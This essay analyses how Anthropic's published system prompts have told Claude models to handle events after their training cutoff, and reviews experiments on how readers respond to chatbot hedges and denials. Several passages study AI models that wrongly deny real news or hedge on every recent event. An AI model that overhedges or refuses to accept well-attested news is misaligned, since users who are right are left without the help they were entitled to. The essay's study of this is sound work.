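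In May 2025, Anthropic added a sentence telling Claude Opus 4 that it "neither agrees with nor denies" claims about things that happened after January 2025. This rule resembles the October 2024 rule but covers less. Its wording allows the reply "Reports of Varga's resignation are unconfirmed", which neither affirms nor denies that she resigned. The October 2024 rule explicitly prohibited that reply, and none of the later cutoff rules do. A model that followed the intent of the later rules would still avoid it, because calling the reports unconfirmed means claiming to know what others have confirmed.

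For a time, the prompt also contained a conflicting instruction. On 31 July 2025, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to point out flaws or a lack of evidence in "unverifiable" claims, among others, instead of validating them. The passage seems meant to discourage flattery and the endorsement of users' pet theories. But without search, Claude can't verify any report of an event after its cutoff, so Anthropic was telling it both to take no position on such reports and to mention the missing evidence. The passage is absent from the September 2025 prompt for Sonnet 4.5.

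A rule about mental health could have a similar side effect. In several prompts, Anthropic tells Claude to watch for users who are losing touch with reality and to avoid reinforcing their beliefs. A model with an old cutoff might apply this rule to a user who reports that American soldiers have seized a foreign president. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic clarified in the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that reasonable disagreements with Claude do not count as detachment from reality, but this helps only if the model judges the disagreement to be reasonable.

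### When search entered the rule

The September 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first to mention the web search tool in its cutoff rule, and it comes closest to the policy with the best payoffs in the Varga example. Anthropic wrote that because Claude cannot know what happened after its cutoff, it "uses the web search tool to find more information". Anthropic also instructed Claude to take special care to search for "specific binary events", such as deaths, elections and appointments. A model with old information is most likely to give a flat denial when asked yes-or-no questions about such events.

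In the same paragraph, Anthropic told Claude not to make overconfident claims about "the validity of search results or lack thereof". This covers both dismissing real pages as fakes, as Gemini 3 did, and treating an empty search as proof that nothing happened. Anthropic also told Claude to present its findings evenhandedly and let the user investigate further. That is sensible when reports conflict, but it could lead to a needless hedge when every major newspaper has reported Varga's letter.

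In November, after seven weeks, Anthropic replaced this version with a rule that Claude should avoid agreeing with or denying claims about events after the cutoff "since, if the search tool is not turned on, it can't verify these claims". Anthropic probably made the change because the September text was written as if search were always available, when users can switch it off. But the new text instructs Claude to tell users that they can turn on search, which is useless advice if search is already on.

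Anthropic may have moved the instruction to search instead of dropping it. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts closely, quotes a reply in which Claude said that other blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on, and listed web search guidelines among them. A model can misdescribe its own instructions, so this is weak evidence of the blocks' exact contents. But Willison concludes that Anthropic hasn't published crucial parts of the prompt. If he is right, the published rule mainly shows what Claude should do when search is off.

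Anthropic strengthened the warnings in its February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude had to state "explicitly" that it often can't know about later events, and the paragraph now mentioned web search several times. The new wording may have come with the new model. It could also be a response to the capture of Maduro on 3 January, but Anthropic left the cutoff rules unchanged when it revised the prompts of three models on 18 January.

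Under the February text, Claude also had to mention any doubt if it was not "absolutely certain" of something it recalled. Claude would hedge far too often if it followed this literally. Under the payoffs used for Varga, a remembered fact 97 per cent likely to be right scores 0.88 on average as a plain answer and 0.55 with a hedge. By September 2026, the wording in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 was just "certain".

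The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 addressed a related fault, in which the model wrongly claims it can't do something. The prompt required Claude to check for a suitable tool before replying that it had no access to something, and to use its tools itself instead of asking users to look things up. But the cutoff paragraph in the same prompt still told Claude to direct users to web search. These instructions are consistent if Claude searches when it can and directs users to the web search setting only when it can't, but the published text doesn't include that condition.

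### One question under different versions of the rule

Suppose that the day after Elena Varga resigns, a user writes, "Elena Varga resigned yesterday. I've read her letter. Will the budget be late?" The replies below are invented, but each follows the rule beside it.

| Rule | A reply that follows it |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | "My knowledge was last updated in April 2024." |
| October 2024 | "A change of minister this close to a budget can delay it. Does her letter name a successor?" |
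| February 2026, search off | "I can't know whether she has resigned, because my information ends in May 2025. She was minister then, but that may have changed. You can turn on web search to check." |
| September 2026, search off | "I can't confirm that without search. Turning it on would get you the latest on the budget." |
| September 2026, search on | "Yes, Reuters reports that she resigned yesterday. Her deputy will present the budget on time." |

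None of the four replies without search denies the resignation, which is a large improvement on "She remains finance minister", but none agrees with the user that it happened, although the user has seen the letter. The October 2024 reply is the most useful because it addresses the question. It would also be the most harmful if the user had believed a forged letter, because it proceeds as though the story were true.

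A conditional reply such as "If Varga has resigned, her deputy can present the budget" avoids most of that risk, because it helps a user who is right without telling a mistaken user anything false. If someone pastes the letter into the conversation, Claude can similarly say that the letter announces a resignation without vouching for it. Both replies satisfy a rule against confirming and denying, so Claude can follow the rule and still be helpful. But the 2026 texts emphasize mentioning the cutoff and using search far more than answering the rest of the question.

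The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean edition of the company's page. The February rule covered all claims about later events, on the grounds that Claude might not have search. The September rule covers only claims that Claude "can't verify without search". This most naturally means that Claude may confirm the resignation once it has searched. Read very literally, it could mean any claim that needs a search to verify, so Claude could not confirm the resignation even after finding the Reuters report. "Claims it has not been able to verify" would be clearer.

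Anthropic also told Fable 5.1 to mention when it states a web address, figure, name or fact that it cannot verify, and to admit ignorance instead of guessing when it has no real basis for an answer. The first instruction is too broad if read strictly, because a model without search cannot verify anything it remembers. Right-or-wrong grading discourages the behaviour that the second instruction asks for.

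### What the rule costs a user who is right

The rule against both confirming and denying requires the model to always abstain on whether the event happened. With the payoffs used for Varga, abstaining is best only if the event is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent likely to have happened. Above that range the model should lean towards confirming, and below it towards denying.

Many reports from users lie above that range. In the earlier example, Varga's departure was about 96 per cent likely once a user mentioned it to a model whose memory was 18 months old. That age is realistic, since in July 2026 Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cutoff is January 2025, as its newest Haiku model. At 96 per cent, a plain confirmation earns 0.84 points on average, which a model that follows the rule gives up.

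A plain denial at the same probability scores −2.84. The rule, under which the model abstains every time, therefore improves its answers only if it would otherwise deny such reports more than about 23 per cent of the time and plainly confirm the rest. Below that rate, the rule makes its answers worse. Anthropic has presumably seen how often Claude denies real events, but the prompts contain no figures.

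The rule is easiest to defend for a model that cannot estimate these probabilities. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini without search could barely distinguish true claims about new events from false ones. Abstaining every time at least keeps such a model from scoring below zero on these claims.

The rule is hardest to defend for scheduled events that have almost certainly happened. Suppose that in August 2026 a user mentioned to Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is the end of May, that the football World Cup was over. The tournament's dates would have been in the training data, and the current date would be in the prompt. Under a strict reading of the rule, Claude still could not agree, although a person who had been out of contact since May would agree without hesitation.

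The rule also causes fewer problems when developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 was dated eight months after the model's stated cutoff. For Fable 5.1, the gap was two months, so the rule covered much less news, at least at first.

Anthropic sets a stricter rule for one subject where an error could do more harm. Claude Opus 5's prompts from autumn 2026 require Claude to look up the product label when someone asks about a dose of over-the-counter medicine for a child. If Claude can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory. When asked for the name of a current minister, it may give its latest information with a warning that it may be outdated. The difference is reasonable because a wrong dose can injure a child, while a wrong name might only send a letter to the wrong minister.

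### Facts that Anthropic supplies by hand

Developers can also describe an event after the cutoff in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the page for that model, contains a notice of about 140 words on the temporary suspension of two other Anthropic models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both three days later to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

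According to the notice, these events fall after Claude's cutoff, so Claude knows of them only from the notice itself. Anthropic instructs Claude to confirm them "accurately and matter-of-factly" if anyone asks, and adds that "it doesn't deny the suspension happened". Claude should also treat the controls as a political topic, give no opinions on them, and search for newer information if it can.

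Willison says the notice is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the export controls. It was already in the prompt of 24 July, the earliest one on the page for Opus 5, so Anthropic may have written it after internal tests, after denials by older models, or as a precaution.

The notice is an exception to the general rule. Without it, a Claude model that lacked search would have to tell a customer that it could neither confirm nor deny that Anthropic had suspended its own product. Anthropic evidently found that unacceptable, and a user asking about Varga's resignation could object to the same kind of answer.

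Anthropic had already used this method in May 2025, when the prompts for several models began stating that Donald Trump had beaten Kamala Harris in November 2024 and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Both events came before the models' stated cutoff of the end of January 2025, so Anthropic apparently did not trust the models to recall them reliably. The tests by Pęzik and colleagues suggest why, since Claude Sonnet 4 could answer almost nothing about news from after December 2024.

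The same election note appears in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 but not in the prompt for Opus 4.5, though both models have a cutoff of May 2025. Either Opus 4.6 had more trouble with the election or someone copied the note from an older text.

Claude Fable 5.1 has no export-control notice. Its stated cutoff is the end of June 2026, so the suspension falls in the last month of its training data, where knowledge tends to be thin. If the election note was necessary for an inauguration 11 days before a cutoff, Fable 5.1 might need a notice about the suspension too.

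Notes like these work for a handful of events. A hundred notes as long as the export-control notice would add 14,000 words to every conversation, and somebody would have to choose the events and keep the descriptions current. A second note in the Opus 5 prompt shows how easily a description can go out of date. It explains why the system sometimes redirects Fable 5 users to Opus 5, and adds that users may be confused because the situation is "very recent!" Anthropic included those words in July, and they were still in the prompt of 9 November. The export-control notice is better designed because it gives exact dates and warns that things may have changed since.

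### How other developers handle the problem

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's public Model Spec asks a model to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does. The age of the model's information matters if someone is about to write to the finance minister, but it may not if they are making conversation about the budget. Anthropic's rule is based on the cutoff date rather than the consequences of an error. It limits mentions of the cutoff to cases where it is relevant, which is close to OpenAI's approach, but it also asks Claude to flag anything that later events could have changed.

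OpenAI's principle alone is harder to apply to news. A model that wrongly treats its information as current has no uncertainty to mention, so it can break the principle without any sign that something is wrong. A rule based on dates still works in that case, because the model only has to identify that the event is later than its cutoff.

The two companies also describe search differently. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may search automatically when current information would help. Anthropic's cutoff rule, in the prompts it has published since November 2025, mostly describes search as something the user turns on. The difference may be smaller in practice, given the unpublished search guidelines that Claude described to Willison. Outsiders' reconstructions of OpenAI's prompts also circulate, and Amani and colleagues used some in experiments. These reconstructions are useful leads, but their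 wording may be wrong or out of date, so they are not reliable evidence of company policy.

Some developers, including Meta for Llama and OpenAI for gpt-oss, give their models dates without instructions for using them. The experiments on assumed dates suggest that models do not reliably work out what the dates imply, which is a reason to prefer Anthropic's fuller wording.

Google's most relevant publication, the Google DeepMind study of date confusion, is about training rather than instructions. Instructions have to overcome any habits left by training, and in Alice Blair's case, Gemini 3 still expressed disbelief even though the system prompt gave the correct date.

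### Whether models follow the instructions

A model may not follow its developer's published instructions. Claude's reply to Wired about Maduro opened with a sentence that reads as a denial, although Anthropic's prompts at the time told Claude to avoid denying such claims. One reply is not enough to tell how often this happens, but the rule did not prevent a denial even on the biggest news story of the day.

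Other instructions had only partial effects in the experiments by Amani and colleagues on search and by Zahraei and colleagues on faithful summaries.

The history of the prompts cannot settle the question either. Anthropic strengthened the ban on casting doubt six weeks after introducing it, perhaps because the first version had failed, or because it had worked and the company wanted to cover more cases. Anthropic may have then removed the ban because the problem had gone, because the ban didn't help, or because someone wanted a shorter prompt.

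Researchers could test the effect of Anthropic's rule directly and fairly easily, because the company publishes the wording and leaves it out of the API. They could ask one Claude model about real and invented events from after its cutoff, with and without the current rule, and count how often it confirmed, hedged, abstained, cast doubt or denied. Adding the October 2024 wording as a third condition would show whether a model needs an explicit ban to stop it from calling real news unconfirmed. Running every condition with search on and off would show whether the current rule makes Claude hold back even after it has found the answer.

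## Experiments on how readers respond to hedged answers

A hedge helps only if readers use it well. A reader told that Elena Varga "appears to have resigned" might check a newspaper, disbelieve a true report, or miss the hedge.

### Who gets news from chatbots

Most people still don't get news from chatbots, but the share who do is growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 15 per cent of American adults got news this way at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. Another 20 per cent did so rarely. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use worldwide at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent. Only 1 per cent in that survey called AI their main source of news.

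According to Pew figures reported in the newsletter Plainspoke (2026), 36 per cent of Americans who use chatbots for news find it difficult to tell what is true, 29 per cent find it easy and 34 per cent are not sure. The first two shares had grown from 33 and 24 per cent a year earlier, while the share who were not sure had fallen from 42 per cent (Pew Research Center, *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*).

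In the new survey, 57 per cent of these users also said they at least sometimes see chatbot news that they think is inaccurate. This figure does not measure how often the news is wrong, because readers may mistake a correct report of a surprising event for an error, or believe a chatbot that wrongly denies an event.

In interviews in the United States and India for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation's *AI Chatbots for News* (2026), users described using chatbots to check stories they suspected were inaccurate. In the Reuters Institute survey, a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. Such users are likely to treat "this is unconfirmed" as a judgment on the story.

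A hedge that relies on readers to check the answer will often fail. Across 27 markets, 9 per cent of survey respondents said they used chatbots for news, and 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so fewer than half of the users report doing so regularly.

### Hedges on the wrong answers

Ideally, a model would hedge only its wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) created this case artificially. People worked with an AI over a series of turns and could accept or reject what it told them. In one condition, the researchers added hedges only to the wrong answers.

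Acceptance of those wrong answers fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of right answers fell only from 79 to 74 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points, so the hedges made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants' ratings of how confident the AI seemed dropped by 50 points, but their estimates of whether it was correct dropped by only 17.

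In another condition, the AI hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high, since a real chatbot cannot check its answers against a key. This put 29 hedges on wrong answers and 13 on right ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 points on the wrong answers it hedged and by 18.4 points on right answers. Neither change was statistically significant, and with so few hedged turns the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. But there is no sign that these hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They seem to have made people more hesitant about both, much like the more cautious model without search in the signal detection example.

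Readers also notice when stated confidence does not match the quality of an answer. Participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer or uncertainty marks on individual words. Some used this information as a cue to start checking, and one recalled having to "really dig" when the score was around 50 per cent. Others complained that they didn't know where the figure came from, or that the AI's certainty did not always match its answers, and they were less willing to base decisions on it.

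*U-Lens* (2026) also points out that in long answers, even when the cues are good, readers have to work out which uncertain parts matter for their purpose and what to do about them. If six paragraphs about Varga's career begin with "Some details may have changed", a reader has to guess whether the doubtful detail is her date of birth or her job.

### The confidence readers infer

Older experiments measured how much confidence people read into a model's wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 Americans each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally don't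 see.

On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated how often the models were right and were poor at telling which answers to trust. Steyvers described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025). A model's internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

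In a second experiment, the models opened their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence closely matched the certainty expressed in these openings. It also rose with the length of the answer, although longer explanations made readers no better at spotting errors. A chatbot that adds four paragraphs of background to "I am not sure whether Varga has resigned" may therefore weaken the hedge's effect.

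Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two already matched, and in these, readers' confidence more closely tracked whether the model was right. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer in 82 per cent of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Participants could better judge when to doubt the model but lacked the information to correct it. For recent news, this suggests that a hedge is much more useful with a link to a current report.

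Small differences in wording can have large effects on whether readers rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on answers to trivia questions when the answers opened with different phrases.

| Opening words | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
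| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The figures are rough. They are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may come down to four judgements. The difference between 4 and 92 per cent is far too large to be explained by a few judgements. A right answer hedged as strongly as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" is little more useful to a reader than an abstention.

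### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared hedges about the speaker ("I'm not sure") with hedges about the state of the evidence ("It's not clear"). They ran the experiment in September 2023 with 404 American participants. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers few lay people would know, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers, half of which were wrong, from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot.

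One of the three groups saw no hedges. The second saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", on half the answers, and the third saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so they were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

Participants who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9 per cent of the time and got 63.9 per cent of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8 per cent and accuracy rose to 72.8 per cent. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but the effects were smaller and not statistically significant. The group without AI was the most accurate, with 74.2 per cent of answers correct.

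Random hedges helped because this AI was no better than a coin toss, so almost anything that made people more suspicious of it would have raised their scores. The next table shows how often participants answered correctly when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Hedge | AI right: plain answer | AI right: hedged answer | AI wrong: plain answer | AI wrong: hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
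| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

A first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong. An impersonal hedge lowered it by 11.7 points and raised it by 15.2. If these effects held for a more accurate AI, first-person hedges placed at random would lower readers' accuracy overall once the AI was right more than 74 per cent of the time, and impersonal ones would do so above 57 per cent. At 90 per cent, roughly what the better chatbots with search scored on the day's news, a first-person hedge would lower readers' accuracy by about 2 points and an impersonal one by about 9. People would probably react differently to a more reliable system, and Kim and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, but hedging at random still does more harm as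 chatbots improve.

The table also suggests that first-person hedges affect how readers respond to answers without a hedge. When the AI was wrong and answered without a hedge, participants who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere were right 43.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for those who never saw a hedge and 32.8 per cent for those who saw impersonal ones. This would make sense if readers took "I'm not sure" as information about the AI, which applies to all its answers, and "It's not clear" as information about one question.

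Participants' explanations partly support this reading. Asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 20.7 per cent of those who saw first-person hedges mentioned its limitations, compared with 7.4 per cent of those who saw impersonal ones. Conflicting sources or a hard question were cited by 51.5 per cent of those who saw impersonal hedges and 41.3 per cent of those who saw first-person ones, though that difference could be due to chance. If readers treat news the same way, some will take "Reports of Varga's resignation are unconfirmed" to mean that journalists disagree about it.

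First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, their intention to use it averaged 2.91 with first-person hedges, 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that chose wording by how much users liked the product would therefore have a reason to prefer "It's not clear", even when the answer is known and the model just lacks the information.

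Hedges led some people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34.1 per cent of the hedged answers and 23.0 per cent of the plain ones, so they did not search for about two-thirds of the hedged answers.

### AI fact checks of true and false headlines

The most relevant experiment on news, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), dates from the early days of ChatGPT. In it, 2,159 Americans saw the same 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some judged whether each headline was accurate, and others whether they would share it. For each headline, the researchers told ChatGPT 3.5 that they had seen the claim that day and asked whether it was likely to be true. Some participants saw these replies under the headlines, some could click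 to see them, some saw fact checks written by humans, and some saw only the headlines.

ChatGPT identified false headlines well but rarely recognised true ones. The next table shows its verdicts and how they affected belief in the headlines among participants who had to see the verdicts, compared with participants who saw only the headlines.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief |
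|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, the same mistake it made in the Maduro case, about 13 fewer participants in every 100 believed the story (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 7 to 19). A denial does not persuade most readers, but it can still do harm when the product has a billion users.

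ChatGPT was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines, and its uncertainty did not significantly change readers' belief in them. On this evidence, hedging about real news does much less damage than denying it. However, the hedged and denied headlines were different stories, and a fairer test would have attached both replies to the same headline.

When ChatGPT's answer about a false headline expressed uncertainty, readers' belief in the headline rose by 9.12 points and their willingness to share it rose by 9.77 points. This is the best evidence that hedged answers can promote false news, but it is weak because it comes from only two headlines and the confidence interval for belief is wide, from under 2 points to over 16.

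ChatGPT's wording may have contributed to the rise in belief. Its unsure replies often began "It is possible that" and continued "I don't have any information on whether this has happened or not", which suggests that the story is plausible before admitting ignorance. Participants may also have compared verdicts. ChatGPT called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so a headline it was merely unsure about might have seemed more credible. But both explanations predict that belief in the 13 true headlines it was unsure about should have risen too, and DeVerna and colleagues found no significant rise. The real reason could be something particular to the two false headlines.

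They also point out that their result conflicts with earlier research suggesting that people may take an uncertain fact check to mean that a claim is false. Both findings could be true, depending on how the fact check is worded and what the reader already believed.

Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact checks did, widening the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, almost entirely by raising belief in the true ones. Helping readers accept real news may therefore matter as much as warning them about hoaxes, and a chatbot cannot do the former if it hedges about every recent event.

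The comparison somewhat favours the human fact-checkers. They gave the correct verdict every time, while ChatGPT identified only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true. The researchers also collected the responses to human fact checks in 2024, a year after the rest, when some participants may already have learned which stories were true.

Among participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict, those who opened it were 29 points more likely than those who did not to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The verdict may not have caused this difference, because participants chose whether to see it. People may open a fact check mostly for stories they already want to believe, and then disregard it. The same could apply to people who ask a chatbot about a rumour.

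In *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna told PsyPost that the study used an outdated version of ChatGPT and that participants saw only a single response. A current chatbot with search would be unsure about far fewer true headlines. The results on how readers respond to a denial or a hedge are likely to stay accurate longer than those on how often ChatGPT produces one.

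### General warnings and constant hedges

A general warning, such as a notice that much online news is false, contains no information about any particular story. It may make readers more suspicious without helping them tell true from false. If so, belief in true news should fall along with belief in hoaxes. Guo and colleagues tested a briefing on misinformation by having language models play American adults. The briefing lowered the simulated adults' belief in true claims with one model but not with another. No real readers took part, so these results are at best predictions about people.

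Only 37 per cent of people surveyed by the Reuters Institute (2026) trust most news most of the time, the lowest level since the institute began measuring trust in 2015. Remarks like ChatGPT's about "social media misinformation" in the Maduro case are likely to reinforce that distrust.

A hedge that appears on every answer doesn't help readers distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is sensible to ignore such a hedge, but readers who learn to do so may also ignore one that matters. This is consistent with the complaints in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* about certainty that did not match the answers. The study by Kim and colleagues used a single session of eight questions, which is too short to show people learning to ignore a hedge.

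Longer use of AI may also leave readers less able to act on a hedge such as "I can't verify this". In *MIT study finds reliance on AI for news verification weakens users' own...*, Conner-Simons describes an experiment in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation once they no longer had it.

A hedge that includes a reason should be harder to ignore, since the reason changes from answer to answer. Readers also have less need to guess why the AI is hedging. A few participants in the medical experiment thought the AI was hedging to avoid liability or to appear more human. A hedge such as "My training data ends in June, so I can't tell whether she has resigned since" rules out those explanations and shows the reader what kind of source would settle the question. The human fact checks in the headline experiment also included reasons, such as whether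 the publisher was trustworthy, but the checks were always right, so it is impossible to tell how much the reasons contributed.

According to the Reuters Institute, Google switches off its AI summaries for certain searches about breaking or developing stories and shows links to original reporting instead. Google doesn't answer these searches itself, but it gives readers sources, which many lack after a hedged answer.

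### A test with breaking news

The medical experiment compared "I'm not sure" with "It's not clear", but it used settled questions. The headline experiment used real news, but the headlines came from an earlier study, and ChatGPT's answers mixed first-person and impersonal hedges. Neither experiment shows whether "I can't verify this" and "This is unconfirmed" affect people differently when they have just heard a piece of news, such as a minister's resignation.

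An experiment that combined the two would need a steady supply of new stories. Each day for several weeks, researchers could pick reports that first appeared within the past three hours, including rumours that later turn out to be false. They would record what news agencies had confirmed at that moment and settle which stories were true afterwards. Each participant would see ten stories, five true and five false, with one of five replies assigned at random:

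- no reply from a chatbot
- "Yes, this happened."
- "I can't verify this, because my training data ends in June."
- "Reports of this are unconfirmed."
- "No, this did not happen."

The replies should be about the same length, because length alone raises confidence. Participants would state how likely they think the story is to be true, and the software would record whether they open a news site before answering. A day later, the researchers would ask again and then tell participants what had happened, because they owe the truth to anyone they have shown a false denial.

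With 1,600 participants, each reply would appear with about 1,600 judgements of true stories. If those judgements were yes-or-no and roughly independent, that would be enough to detect a 5-point difference in belief about four times in five. DeVerna and colleagues recruited more people than that, but they had only two hedged false headlines. The number of stories matters as much as the number of people, so this experiment would need dozens of stories of each kind.

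The most informative comparison would be between the two cautious replies on true stories that agencies had already confirmed. If "unconfirmed" lowers belief and "I can't verify this" does not, readers are taking "unconfirmed" as a report about the evidence, and developers have good reason to ban it when the model has not searched. If both lower belief equally, the distinction matters for accuracy but makes little difference to readers. On stories that were unconfirmed at the time, "unconfirmed" would be the more informative reply, and it should reduce belief in the false ones.

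A two-week experiment could test whether people learn to ignore constant hedges. One group would use a chatbot that hedges every answer about recent events, and another would use one that hedges only when reliable reports have not settled the point. On the last day, both groups would receive the same hedged answer about a false rumour, and the researchers would count how many people in each group checked it.
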